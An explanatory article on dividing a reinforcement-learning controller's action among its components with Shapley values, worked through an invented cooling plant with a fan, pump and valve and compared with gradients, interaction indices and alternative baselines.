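# Using Shapley values to attribute a reinforcement-learning controller's actions to their components

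## Controllers with several outputs, and the Shapley value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. Many programs trained this way control machinery, and most machinery needs several settings chosen at once. A robot arm needs a torque for every joint, and a cooling plant needs a fan speed, a pump flow and a valve opening. An engineer may want to know how much each setting contributed to a good or bad result. One way to work this out is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s.

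Real controllers can have far more than three outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the program received about fifty measurements of plant, weather and load and recommended twelve numerical setpoints, plus on-off settings for equipment. The buildings' existing controllers then tracked the setpoints. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment built around a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In this environment, the controller of a server cabinet sets the coolant's supply temperature, the pump's flow rate, and a valve for each group of servers. The valve openings must add up to one, because coolant that does not flow through one branch has to flow through another.

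### States, actions and returns

A small invented plant, with one fan, one pump and one valve under a single controller, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. At each time step the controller receives the state $s$, a list of numbers such as the water temperature, the outdoor temperature and the heat load. It answers with an action $a$, here a vector with three entries:

$$a = (a_{\text{fan}},\ a_{\text{pump}},\ a_{\text{valve}}) = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.8).$$

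Each entry of the action is called an action component, or action dimension. After the controller acts, the plant moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward $r$, a single number however many components the action has. For the cooling towers of Frontier, Naug and colleagues use minus the total power consumption as the reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and use costs in place of rewards.

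One reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. Slowing the pump saves power now and leaves warmer water for the next hour. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of −5, −4 and −4 before the run ends, the return is −5 − 3.6 − 3.24 = −11.84.

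The controller's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for turning states into actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $a = \pi(s)$. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ from which the controller draws its action, so the same state can produce a fan speed of 0.58 one time and 0.63 another. This variation is useful in training because the controller has to try different actions to find better ones.

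Two functions describe how good a situation is under a given policy. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the controller follows its policy throughout. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the controller takes action $a$ first, whether or not its policy would have, and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

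which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual conduct in that state. Suppose a stochastic policy takes one action three times in four, with an action value of −20, and another action one time in four, with −24. Then $V(s) = -21$, and the advantages are +1 and −3. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action they average to zero, and Murphy shows that this holds for any policy.

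$Q$ takes the whole action vector and returns one number. If $Q(s,a)$ is −20 for the setting (0.6, 0.4, 0.8), $Q$ does not divide the −20 among the fan, pump and valve.

For anything as complicated as a cooling plant nobody knows these functions exactly, so learning algorithms estimate them, in deep reinforcement learning with neural networks of many layers. Actor-critic methods train two things side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned function that predicts returns, and the kind that can score an arbitrary action is a learned $Q(s,a)$. (Murphy uses "critic" more widely, for a learned $V$ or a learned advantage too.)

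Some methods also learn a world model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The controller can then run inside the model, where its mistakes waste only computing time. A rollout is a run of the controller from a given state, whether in a world model, a simulator or the plant itself. The Frontier simulation is not a world model in this sense, because engineers wrote it from a description of the pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, whereas a world model is learned from recorded data.

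### Dividing a joint result

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together. A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a payoff function $v$, also called the characteristic function. A coalition $C$ is any subset of the players, including the empty one, and $v$ assigns each coalition a number $v(C)$. This $v$ is unrelated to the $V$ of a state. Textbooks usually set $v(\emptyset)$, the payoff with no players, to zero, but any fixed value works.

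Player $i$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $C$ is the change in payoff when $i$ joins it, $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$. This depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a writer alone could sell a story for \$30, an illustrator alone could sell a set of drawings for \$50, and the two together could sell a picture book for \$120. The writer's marginal contribution is \$30 if the writer joins first and \$70 if the illustrator is already there. The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join.

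| Order of arrival | Writer adds | Illustrator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writer, then illustrator | 30 | 90 |
| Illustrator, then writer | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 70 |

The shares are \$50 and \$70, which add up to \$120. Working separately, the writer would make \$30 and the illustrator \$50, so \$40 of the total exists only because they work together. This \$40 is the interaction, and the rule splits it equally, so the writer gets \$30 + \$20 and the illustrator gets \$50 + \$20. The rule also applies when working together reduces the total. If the joint book would sell for only \$60, the interaction would be −\$20 and each would bear half of the loss, leaving \$20 for the writer and \$40 for the illustrator.

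For any number of players the average over orders is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v\big(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big) \Big],$$

where $O$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $P_i(O)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $O$. Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, though, and lead to the same marginal contribution. If the coalition $C$ comes first, its members can arrive in $|C|!$ orders, and the players still to come after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|C|-1)!$ orders. Collecting the equal terms gives the usual form, a sum over every coalition that does not contain $i$:

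$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \Big[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \Big]\,\frac{(n-1-|C|)!\;|C|!}{n!}.$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single other player and 1/3 for the other two together. The second form also takes less computation, because twelve players have 479,001,600 possible orders but only 4,096 coalitions.

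*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives a three-player example of how the weights are applied. Player 1 can earn 300 with either player 2 or player 3, all three together also earn 300, and every other coalition earns nothing. Player 1 adds 300 when joining player 2, player 3 or both, so its share is 300/6 + 300/6 + 300/3 = 200. Player 2 adds 300 only when joining player 1 alone, so its share is 300/6 = 50, and player 3 gets the same. Players 2 and 3 each get a share even though either can replace the other, because in some orders one of them joins player 1 before the other does.

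### The properties that fix the rule

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable convention among many. The case for it rests on four properties.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole difference between everybody being present and nobody being present:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

Symmetry means that two players who always make the same difference get the same share. If $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $C$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. The results can be surprising. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A motion needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it but no party can pass it alone. Each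 party therefore gets one third, including the party with two seats.

Linearity concerns combinations of games. If $u$ and $w$ are two payoff functions for the same players, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers, then

$$\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(w).$$

Narahari illustrates the linearity of the Shapley value with a cricket match in which the toss matters. One game describes the team after it wins the toss, and another describes the same team after it loses. A player's share before the toss is the average of the player's shares in the two games, weighted by the probabilities of winning and losing the toss. So when a payoff is an average over random runs, dividing each run's payoff among the players and then averaging their shares gives the same answer as averaging the payoffs first and dividing once.

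Under the null-player property, a player who never changes a coalition's value gets nothing. If $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C)$ for every coalition $C$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule has all these properties. The argument is short enough to follow on the picture book. For any group $D$ of players, consider the bare game $w_D$ that pays 1 to a coalition containing all of $D$ and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside $D$ are null players there and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|D|$. That leaves no freedom in the bare games, and every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of bare games in exactly one way. The picture book is 30 times the writer's bare game, plus 50 times the illustrator's, plus 40 times the game that needs both. Linearity then forces the answer: 30 + 20 and 50 +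 20, as before. (A starting level other than zero changes nothing, since only differences in payoff enter the shares.)

Some sources state the theorem with three axioms and others with four. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives Shapley's original three. Its efficiency axiom requires the members of any "carrier", a coalition that includes every player who affects the payoff, to divide the whole payoff among themselves. That axiom covers both efficiency and the null-player property of the modern list. Beechey and colleagues list all four and say that the last, the null-player property, follows from the other three, which is incorrect when efficiency takes its plain modern form. Equal division is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it violates the null-player property because a cousin of the writer and the illustrator who contributes nothing would still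 receive \$40.

Dropping efficiency also allows other rules. The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. In the 49–49–2 parliament, it gives each party one half. This ranks the parties as the Shapley value does, but the values add up to 3/2 instead of 1, the value of winning the vote, so they are not shares of that total.

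### Players that cannot leave

Shapley's original purpose was to measure what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player (*A value for n-person games*, 1953; put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009). The paper adopts assumptions from earlier game theory, including that players can transfer payoffs to one another and that the payoff function represents the game adequately. When the players are columns in a data table, the first assumption no longer matters because columns receive no payoff, and the second becomes the main concern.

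Machine learning borrowed the rule to explain predictions. An earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), uses the example of a model that predicts the quality of a wine from its acidity, pH, alcohol content and so on. The players are the input values for one particular wine, and the payoff of the full coalition is the model's prediction. The payoff of acidity and alcohol without pH is harder to define, because a trained model that takes pH as an input can't compute anything without a value for it.

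The first solution was to train a separate model for every subset of inputs, and with thirty inputs that means more than a billion models. The usual solution now is to keep the one model and replace the missing values. Write $x_C$ for the inputs that are present and $x'_{\bar C}$ for substitutes in the other slots. Then

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_C,\ x'_{\bar C})\big],$$

where $f$ is the model and the average runs over wines $x'$ from the data. An input is "absent" when its slot holds a substitute. With every slot filled in this way, $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average prediction, and by efficiency the shares explain why this wine's prediction differs from that average. A single fixed number can also serve as the replacement value, or baseline, and so can draws that take account of the inputs still present.

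Anything that can be replaced in this way can be a player, including a controller's outputs as well as a model's inputs. Shapley's theorem applies only once $v$ is defined, so the analyst must first choose the players, the payoff and what replaces an absent player. For example, suppose that the acidity reading raises a wine's predicted score from 5 to 7, and that tasters gave the wine a 5. Acidity's share is +2 if the payoff is the prediction, but negative if the payoff is accuracy, because the reading made the prediction worse.

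The choice of replacement value can matter just as much. Suppose a model prices rugs by multiplying length by width and charging \$10 per square metre, so a rug 3 metres long and 4 metres wide costs \$120. If an absent measurement is replaced with zero, the price is zero unless both measurements are present. The whole \$120 is then due to their interaction, and length and width get \$60 each. If an absent length is instead replaced with 1 metre and an absent width with 2 metres, the starting price is \$20. Adding only the length raises it to \$60, and adding only the width raises it to \$40. Averaging over the two orders in which the measurements can be added gives \$60 to length and \$40 to width.

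## Action components as players

Suppose that at noon the controller of the small cooling plant changes the fan, the pump and the valve, and the afternoon goes well. An engineer could use Shapley values to find how much of the benefit came from each setting, with the controller's outputs as the players. She could also use them to find how much the outdoor temperature and the heat load each had to do with the fan going to 0.6, with the controller's inputs as the players. To find which actions in the training records made the controller good at this, she would use those actions as the players. Component attribution deals only with the outputs.

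It is hard to tell from a paper's title what it treats as players. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends Shapley explanations to "multi-action" environments, meaning that the controller picks one action from a longer list, such as nine moves in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Its players are sixteen features that a neural network extracts from the screen. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does use actions as players, but each player is the whole action at one time step. This method could divide a day's result between the noon decision and the one o'clock decision, but it would not divide the noon decision's share among its components.

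### The definition

Let $a$ be the action that the controller took in state $s$, and let $a'$ be a vector of replacement values, one per component. The payoff of a coalition $C$ of components is

$$v(C) = Q(s,\ a_C,\ a'_{\bar C}),$$

where $a_C$ holds the chosen settings of the components in $C$ and $a'_{\bar C}$ holds replacement values for the rest. The component attribution is the set of Shapley values of this game. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the same construction for any function and any vector of inputs, under the name Baseline Shapley. Here the function is $Q$ with the state held fixed, so the state is not a player and the shares hold for that state only.

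By the efficiency property, the shares add up to $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$, the gain over the replacement action $a'$. This gain can be large even when $Q(s,a)$ is poor. Using the advantage instead of $Q$ gives the same shares, because $V(s)$ is the same for every coalition and cancels in every difference. The shares do depend on $a'$, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) warns that choosing a default action by hand requires close knowledge of the task. For the cooling plant, idle settings are an adequate default for now.

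The closest published calculation is in *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses the formula above. It treats the joints of a simulated robot as players and sets the absent joints' actions to zero in $Q$. But each joint has its own small policy, which receives only measurements from around that joint, and the shares are used in training to make actions with a positive share more likely. The experiments test how well the robots learn and don't test the shares as explanations. Nobody seems to have published a study that divides one action of a finished controller among its components and checks the division against something known.

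### Other results to divide

$Q$ is a convenient payoff because a trained critic can score any action in a fraction of a second, but it is only a prediction. Beechey and colleagues point out that, for observations, the Shapley values of a value function explain the function as a predictor, not how well the agent performs. The same applies to action components. If the critic overestimates what the pump can do, the pump's share will be too large, even though the shares still add up exactly.

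Measured return avoids this problem. An analyst resets a simulator to the noon state, applies the chosen settings for the components in $C$ and replacement values for the others, lets the controller run as usual from there, and adds up the rewards. The shares then measure the settings' effects in the simulator, regardless of the critic's predictions. This takes at least one rollout per coalition, and many more if the plant or the policy is random.

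In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) treat whole agents as players and measured reward as the payoff. An absent agent does nothing, acts at random, or copies the action of an agent that is present. They conclude that the resulting Shapley values give only an average contribution over many episodes and cannot explain a single action. This holds for their set-up, where an absent agent stays absent for the whole episode and different episodes are hard to compare. It applies less to a simulator that can return to one saved state and change only the first action. Chance still affects what happens after that action, so the result is an average over possible continuations, but they all start from the same decision.

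The payoff can also be a safety cost, such as the expected number of minutes that any server spends above its temperature limit. A positive share then means that the component's setting increased that cost. Dividing the safety cost and the electricity bill separately is often useful, because a component's share of the total can hide two large, opposing effects. If a higher total is better, a pump's share of +3 might combine +8 for preventing overheating with −5 for its own power consumption. Linearity guarantees that the two parts add up to the share of the total, provided that the total is the sum of the two payoffs.

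When the payoff is the predicted next state, the shares explain a physical change but don't measure whether it was good. If the water is predicted to be 2 °C cooler in five minutes, the shares are in degrees. Each predicted quantity needs its own division, so a state with forty entries gives forty sets of shares. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) uses a simpler method for training, which assigns one physical quantity to each action dimension and credits the dimension with the change in that quantity. When the quantities are coupled, this is an approximation that holds only if each dimension has little effect on the other quantities. In a cooling plant, the fan and the pump both affect the water temperature, and a Shapley division can give each a share of the change.

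The payoff need not be physical or related to reward. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) credits an agent's action for its effect on teammates' policies, such as how certain their next choices become. An analyst can compute this effect from the policies alone, without rewards or a critic.

### The fan, the pump and the valve

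Here are invented predictions from the plant's critic, in dollars saved over the rest of the day. Components outside the coalition stay at their idle settings.

| Components at their chosen settings | Payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Fan | 14 |
| Pump | 10 |
| Valve | 11 |
| Fan and pump | 20 |
| Fan and valve | 15 |
| Pump and valve | 11 |
| All three | 21 |

The chosen action is worth 11 more than the idle one. With the three-player weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the fan's share is

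$$\phi_{\text{fan}} = \frac{14-10}{3} + \frac{20-10}{6} + \frac{15-11}{6} + \frac{21-11}{3} = 7.$$

The pump's marginal contributions are 0 when it joins the idle plant, 6 when it joins the fan, 0 when it joins the valve and 6 when it joins both:

$$\phi_{\text{pump}} = \frac{0}{3} + \frac{6}{6} + \frac{0}{6} + \frac{6}{3} = 3.$$

The valve adds 1 to every coalition, so its share is 1. The shares are 7, 3 and 1, and they sum to 11 as they should.

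The pump's share looks odd at first. Speeding up the pump while the fan idles is worth nothing, since more water flows past still air. The 3 comes entirely from its work with the fan. Together, the fan and the pump raise the payoff from 10 to 20, whereas the fan alone raises it by 4 and the pump alone by 0. The remaining 6 is their pairwise interaction:

$$v(\{\text{fan},\text{pump}\}) - v(\{\text{fan}\}) - v(\{\text{pump}\}) + v(\emptyset) = 20 - 14 - 10 + 10 = 6.$$

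The same calculation gives zero for the fan and valve (15 − 14 − 11 + 10) and for the pump and valve (11 − 10 − 11 + 10), and there is no extra effect when all three are present. The value of any combination is therefore 10, plus 4 if the fan is present, 1 if the valve is present, and 6 if the fan and pump are both present. The Shapley value splits the 6 equally between the fan and pump, so the fan gets 4 + 3 = 7, the pump gets 3 and the valve gets 1.

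The equal split doesn't measure engineering effort or electricity, or whether the pump or the fan would be easier to do without. The pump is worth 6 when the fan is running and nothing when it isn't, so an engineer who reads "pump: 3" as the pump's worth will be wrong in both cases.

These eight combinations can also show where a critic goes wrong. Suppose rollouts agree with the critic except that the fan and pump together reach only 17, and all three only 18. The measured shares are then 5.5, 1.5 and 1. By linearity, subtracting these from the critic's shares gives the Shapley values of the critic's error, which are 1.5 for the fan, 1.5 for the pump and 0 for the valve. The critic overestimates the combined effect of the fan and pump by 3.

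### Changing one component at a time

A simpler method is to return one component to idle, leaving the others unchanged, and measure the loss. For the pump, the loss is 21 − 15 = 6. Another is to start from the idle action and turn on one component, which for the pump gives a gain of 0. Both numbers are marginal contributions used in the Shapley value.

| | Added to the idle action | Average when one other is on | Removed from the full action | Shapley value |
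|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Pump | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Valve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 11 | 17 | 11 |

Adding components one at a time to the idle action misses their interaction, so the summed gains fall 6 short of the true gain. Removing them one at a time from the full action counts the interaction twice, so the sum is 6 too high. In this plant, the Shapley value is halfway between the two results, as it is whenever components interact only in pairs. When three or more components interact, the Shapley value is generally not the midpoint, and mid-sized coalitions provide information that neither method captures.

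For some purposes, the one-at-a-time numbers are the better choice. If the pump is about to fail, the operator needs the 6. Training can use these numbers too. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) gives each action coordinate its own advantage: $Q$ for the action taken, minus the average of $Q$ over the settings the policy might have drawn for that coordinate, with the other coordinates held fixed. This removes the coordinate from the full action, but replaces its setting with a random draw instead of the idle setting. A version that takes less computation uses the coordinate's average setting. Wu and colleagues found faster learning on standard control tasks and also tried the method on an artificial task with 2,000 action dimensions. The numbers don't need to sum to a total for this use. They only need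 to show whether each coordinate's setting did better than its usual ones, given what the others did.

Han and colleagues compared ways of assigning credit to joints by training two simulated robots, a cheetah that runs in a plane and a four-legged "ant" that moves in three dimensions. They tried Shapley values, Banzhaf values, removing one joint at a time, and coalitions of a single fixed size. The cheetah learned poorly when each joint's credit came from adding it to an otherwise idle robot, but learned well with medium-sized coalitions. The ant earned high rewards with every coalition size tried. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cheetah's joints depend on one another more than the ant's do. This fits the arithmetic above, since different coalition sizes can give different credit only if the joints interact.

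Dividing the credit among joints helped, but several ways of dividing it helped about equally, so the results do not clearly support Shapley's particular weights. On the ant, Banzhaf credit reached a reward of 1,000 in about 50 training steps, compared with around 150 for a single signal shared by all joints, and it also finished with the highest reward. Removing one joint at a time did fairly well on both robots.

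### The gradient of the critic

A neural-network critic also provides the gradient of $Q$, which measures how fast $Q$ changes with each component. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of a linear model's coefficients, and the gradient times the input value as a reasonable starting point for attribution. But the gradient only describes small changes around the chosen action, which may be far from idle.

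To see the difference, let $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_v$ run from 0 at the idle setting to 1 at the chosen setting. One function that matches all eight payoffs is

$$Q = 10 + 4x_f + x_v + 6x_f x_p.$$

The formula's gradient at the chosen action is (10, 6, 1), which matches the payoff lost by removing each component on its own. At the idle action it is (4, 0, 1), which matches the payoff gained by adding each component on its own. Replacing every $x$ in the formula with $2x - x^2$ leaves the eight payoffs unchanged, because $2x - x^2$ is also 0 at idle and 1 at the chosen setting. The Shapley values are therefore still 7, 3 and 1, but the gradient at the chosen action becomes (0, 0, 0) because $2x - x^2$ levels off there.

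Near-zero gradients are not unusual in reinforcement learning. Some actor-critic methods train the actor by adjusting its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, until the gradient reaches zero. The better the actor has learned to exploit the critic, the closer the gradient is to zero for every action component that isn't at a limit. A small gradient then usefully indicates that a component's setting is well tuned, but it doesn't show that the component contributed little.

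Flat regions cause the same failure elsewhere in machine learning. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced all of the output. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual point. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes the method, with $F$ for the model, as

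$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients gives 7, 3 and 1 for both versions of the cooling plant, matching the Shapley values. This match is partly luck. If the joint term were $6x_f x_p^2$, the eight payoffs and the Shapley values would again be unchanged, but integrated gradients would give 6, 4 and 1, because the pump's setting affects the joint term more along the line than the fan's does. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* traces integrated gradients to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, a method for quantities that can vary continuously. The Shapley calculation above uses only "idle" and "chosen" for each component, so it works for equipment that is either on or off and for returns from a simulator that provides no gradient.

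People could also mistake a component's range for its share of the result. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest advantage predicted for any of the component's settings in the current state. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) weights each component by its range and tests credit methods on a small artificial task whose right answer is known. The controller can read from the state which of two components currently matters and what that component's target is. Hitting the target adds 1 to the reward, missing it subtracts 1, and any nonzero value of the other component subtracts 0.1.

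Suppose the replacement value is zero and the target is nonzero. If the important component hits its target and the other is needlessly nonzero, the payoffs are −1 for neither component, 1 for the important one alone, −1.1 for the other alone and 0.9 for both. The Shapley values are 2 and −0.1 and the ranges are 2 and 0.1, so the two measures agree on size. If the important component instead takes a wrong nonzero setting, its range is still 2, because the range measures how much the component's setting could change the payoff. Its Shapley value falls to 0, because it measures what the chosen setting achieved compared with the replacement, and both miss the target.

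### Reporting interactions

Very different plants can have the same list of single shares. The table shows three plants that each have two fans, A and B. In each plant, the idle payoff is 10 and the payoff with both fans on is 16.

| | A alone | B alone | Shapley values | Interaction | Loss if one fan is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fans | 13 | 13 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Either fan is enough | 16 | 16 | 3 and 3 | −6 | 0 |
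| Both fans needed | 10 | 10 | 3 and 3 | +6 | 6 |

The shares are identical, but an operator who must take a fan out of service would want to know which plant it is. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe this as the main limitation of the Shapley value in their paper on *shapiq*, a software package for such calculations. The value gives no insight into synergy (a positive interaction) or redundancy (a negative one). Their example is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only when used together.

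With more than two components, the interaction of a pair can depend on what else is switched on. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the general form for components $i$ and $j$ joining a coalition $C$ as

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C).$$

The interaction between two components, given a coalition that contains neither, is the gain from adding both minus the sum of the gains from adding each alone. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this difference over all such coalitions. In the cooling plant, the fan and pump interact by 6 with the valve idle and by 21 − 15 − 11 + 11 = 6 with the valve set, so their index is 6.

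Adding that 6 to the Shapley values 7, 3 and 1 gives 17, which is 6 too much because the single shares already contain the interaction. Tsai and colleagues point out that this index lacks efficiency once it covers pairs. Other indices first remove the joint effects from the single shares. For the cooling plant, they all give 4 for the fan, 0 for the pump, 1 for the valve and 6 for the fan and pump together, which sum to 11. This list is easier to interpret than 7, 3 and 1, and I expect an engineer would ask for it.

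The indices give different results when three components interact at once. Suppose that all three settings together reached 24 dollars instead of 21, with the extra 3 dollars appearing only when all three are on. A list restricted to singles and pairs must divide that 3 among them. The Shapley–Taylor index adds 1 to each of the three pairs. Faith-Shap, which chooses the numbers that best reproduce the payoffs of all coalitions, adds 1.5 to each pair and subtracts 0.5 from each single component. Both sets of adjustments add up to 3, and no universally accepted axiom determines which index to use. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor assigns too much to the largest groups in the list. Faith-Shap, their own index, can give a component a negative number that doesn't reflect its effect alone, which is hard to explain to a plant operator.

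A longer list of terms predicts the payoffs more accurately but is harder to read. For the cooling plant, the single shares are off by 3 for four of the eight combinations. For example, they predict 13 for the pump alone, where the critic gives 10. Adding a term for the one interacting pair makes every prediction exact. But a controller with twelve setpoints has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and Muschalik and colleagues describe the choice of maximum group size as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

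Interactions may also be absent because of the critic's design. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, study critics that are sums of separate terms, one for each part of the action, such as each drug in a combination of treatments. For such a critic, every interaction is zero and all the measures above are equal, except the gradient and the range. Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if the problem splits into parallel parts with separate dynamics, rewards and policies, though it can also be exact in other cases. When it is not exact, the fitted terms absorb the interactions that the critic can't represent. For example, an additive critic fitted with equal weight to the eight cooling payoffs would credit the pump with 3 whichever other components are present, even when the pump acts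 alone and its true gain is zero.

A controller can perform well even if its critic models the interactions between components incorrectly. In a one-step example with two components, Tang and colleagues found that the additive critic estimated the values incorrectly whenever the components interacted, but still ranked the best action first in a wide range of cases.

### Redundant and opposing actuators

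Redundancy makes important equipment look minor. If six identical fans can each do the whole job and the job is worth 6, each fan gets a Shapley value of 1. Removing any one fan changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time test gives all six a zero, even though the plant needs at least one of them. An analyst who knows that the fans back one another up can treat them as a single player, which then gets the full 6. If the redundancy isn't known, strongly negative pairwise interactions suggest it when there are two fans. With six fans, it helps to test removing whole groups as well.

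Components that work against each other can each have a Shapley value of 0. In one of Flavin and Sen's test environments, particles push boulders towards landmarks, and particles on opposite sides of a boulder can stop it. Suppose either of two pushers alone would bring a boulder to a landmark and earn 5, but together they earn 0, the same as doing nothing. Each pusher adds 5 if it comes first and −5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, and the interaction between the two is −10.

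Two rotors that keep a drone from spinning give the opposite pattern. Either rotor alone sets the drone turning, for a payoff of −5, while the drone stays steady, for a payoff of 0, if both are on or both are off. The Shapley values are again 0 and 0, but the interaction is +10. With both on, switching off one pusher would raise the payoff by 5, whereas switching off one rotor would lower it by 5. A component that never affects the payoff always gets a Shapley value of zero, but components that do affect it can also get zero.

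## What an absent component is set to

The fan, pump and valve got shares of 7, 3 and 1 because absent components were set to idle. The shares always add up to the gain over the replacement action, so the choice of replacement determines what the controller's action is compared with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly treats Shapley values as answers to the question of why a model gave this output rather than the reference output.

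An absent component could be set to a neutral value if one were available, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) says that tabular data rarely contain one, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that one may not exist. The choice is somewhat easier for machines, since many have an off switch. But "off" is a specific state with its own effects, and an engineer may care more about a different comparison.

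### Six possible replacements

If absent components are set to idle, the shares measure what the action achieved compared with doing nothing. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) does this by replaying one step in a simulator without the water or other suppression that an agent applied. Zero is less reliable than a true idle setting because its meaning depends on the component. A steering angle of zero means straight ahead, a robot joint with zero torque goes limp, and a valve set to zero is half open if the software scales every setting to run from −1 to 1. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the actions of absent units in the video game StarCraft II with a vector of zeros "for convenience". They could judge the result by how often the trained units won, but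 an explanation has no such test, so its zero needs a clear meaning.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that replacing absent inputs with zero always gives a zero share to an input whose value is already zero. The same holds for any component that already sits at its replacement value. If the controller's most useful choice was to switch the fan off, a comparison with idle, where the fan is also off, gives the fan no credit.

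If absent components keep their previous settings, the shares measure the effect of the changes the controller has just made. Suppose the pump had been at its present setting since the morning, and the controller moved only the fan and the valve at noon. The pump then keeps running even when it is counted as absent, which changes two of the eight payoffs.

| Components at their chosen settings | Payoff, others idle | Payoff, others at previous settings |
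|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Fan | 14 | 20 |
| Pump | 10 | 10 |
| Valve | 11 | 11 |
| Fan and pump | 20 | 20 |
| Fan and valve | 15 | 21 |
| Pump and valve | 11 | 11 |
| All three | 21 | 21 |

The fan now adds 10 to every coalition, the pump adds nothing and the valve adds 1, so their shares are 10, 0 and 1. The fan gets all of the 6 that it used to split with the pump. The total is still 11 only because running the pump alone is worth the same as leaving everything idle. Both lists are correct, but an engineer should use 10, 0 and 1 to see what the noon decision changed, and 7, 3 and 1 to see what the three settings achieve together. Previous settings are a poor choice when the important decision was to leave a component unchanged, because an unchanged component always gets zero.

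A third option is the setting a human operator or the old controller would have chosen in the same state. The shares then measure improvement over existing practice. If the old controller would have run the fan and pump the same way but left the valve idle, the shares are 0, 0 and 1. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone who has to justify the new controller, but it requires a record of what the old one would have done.

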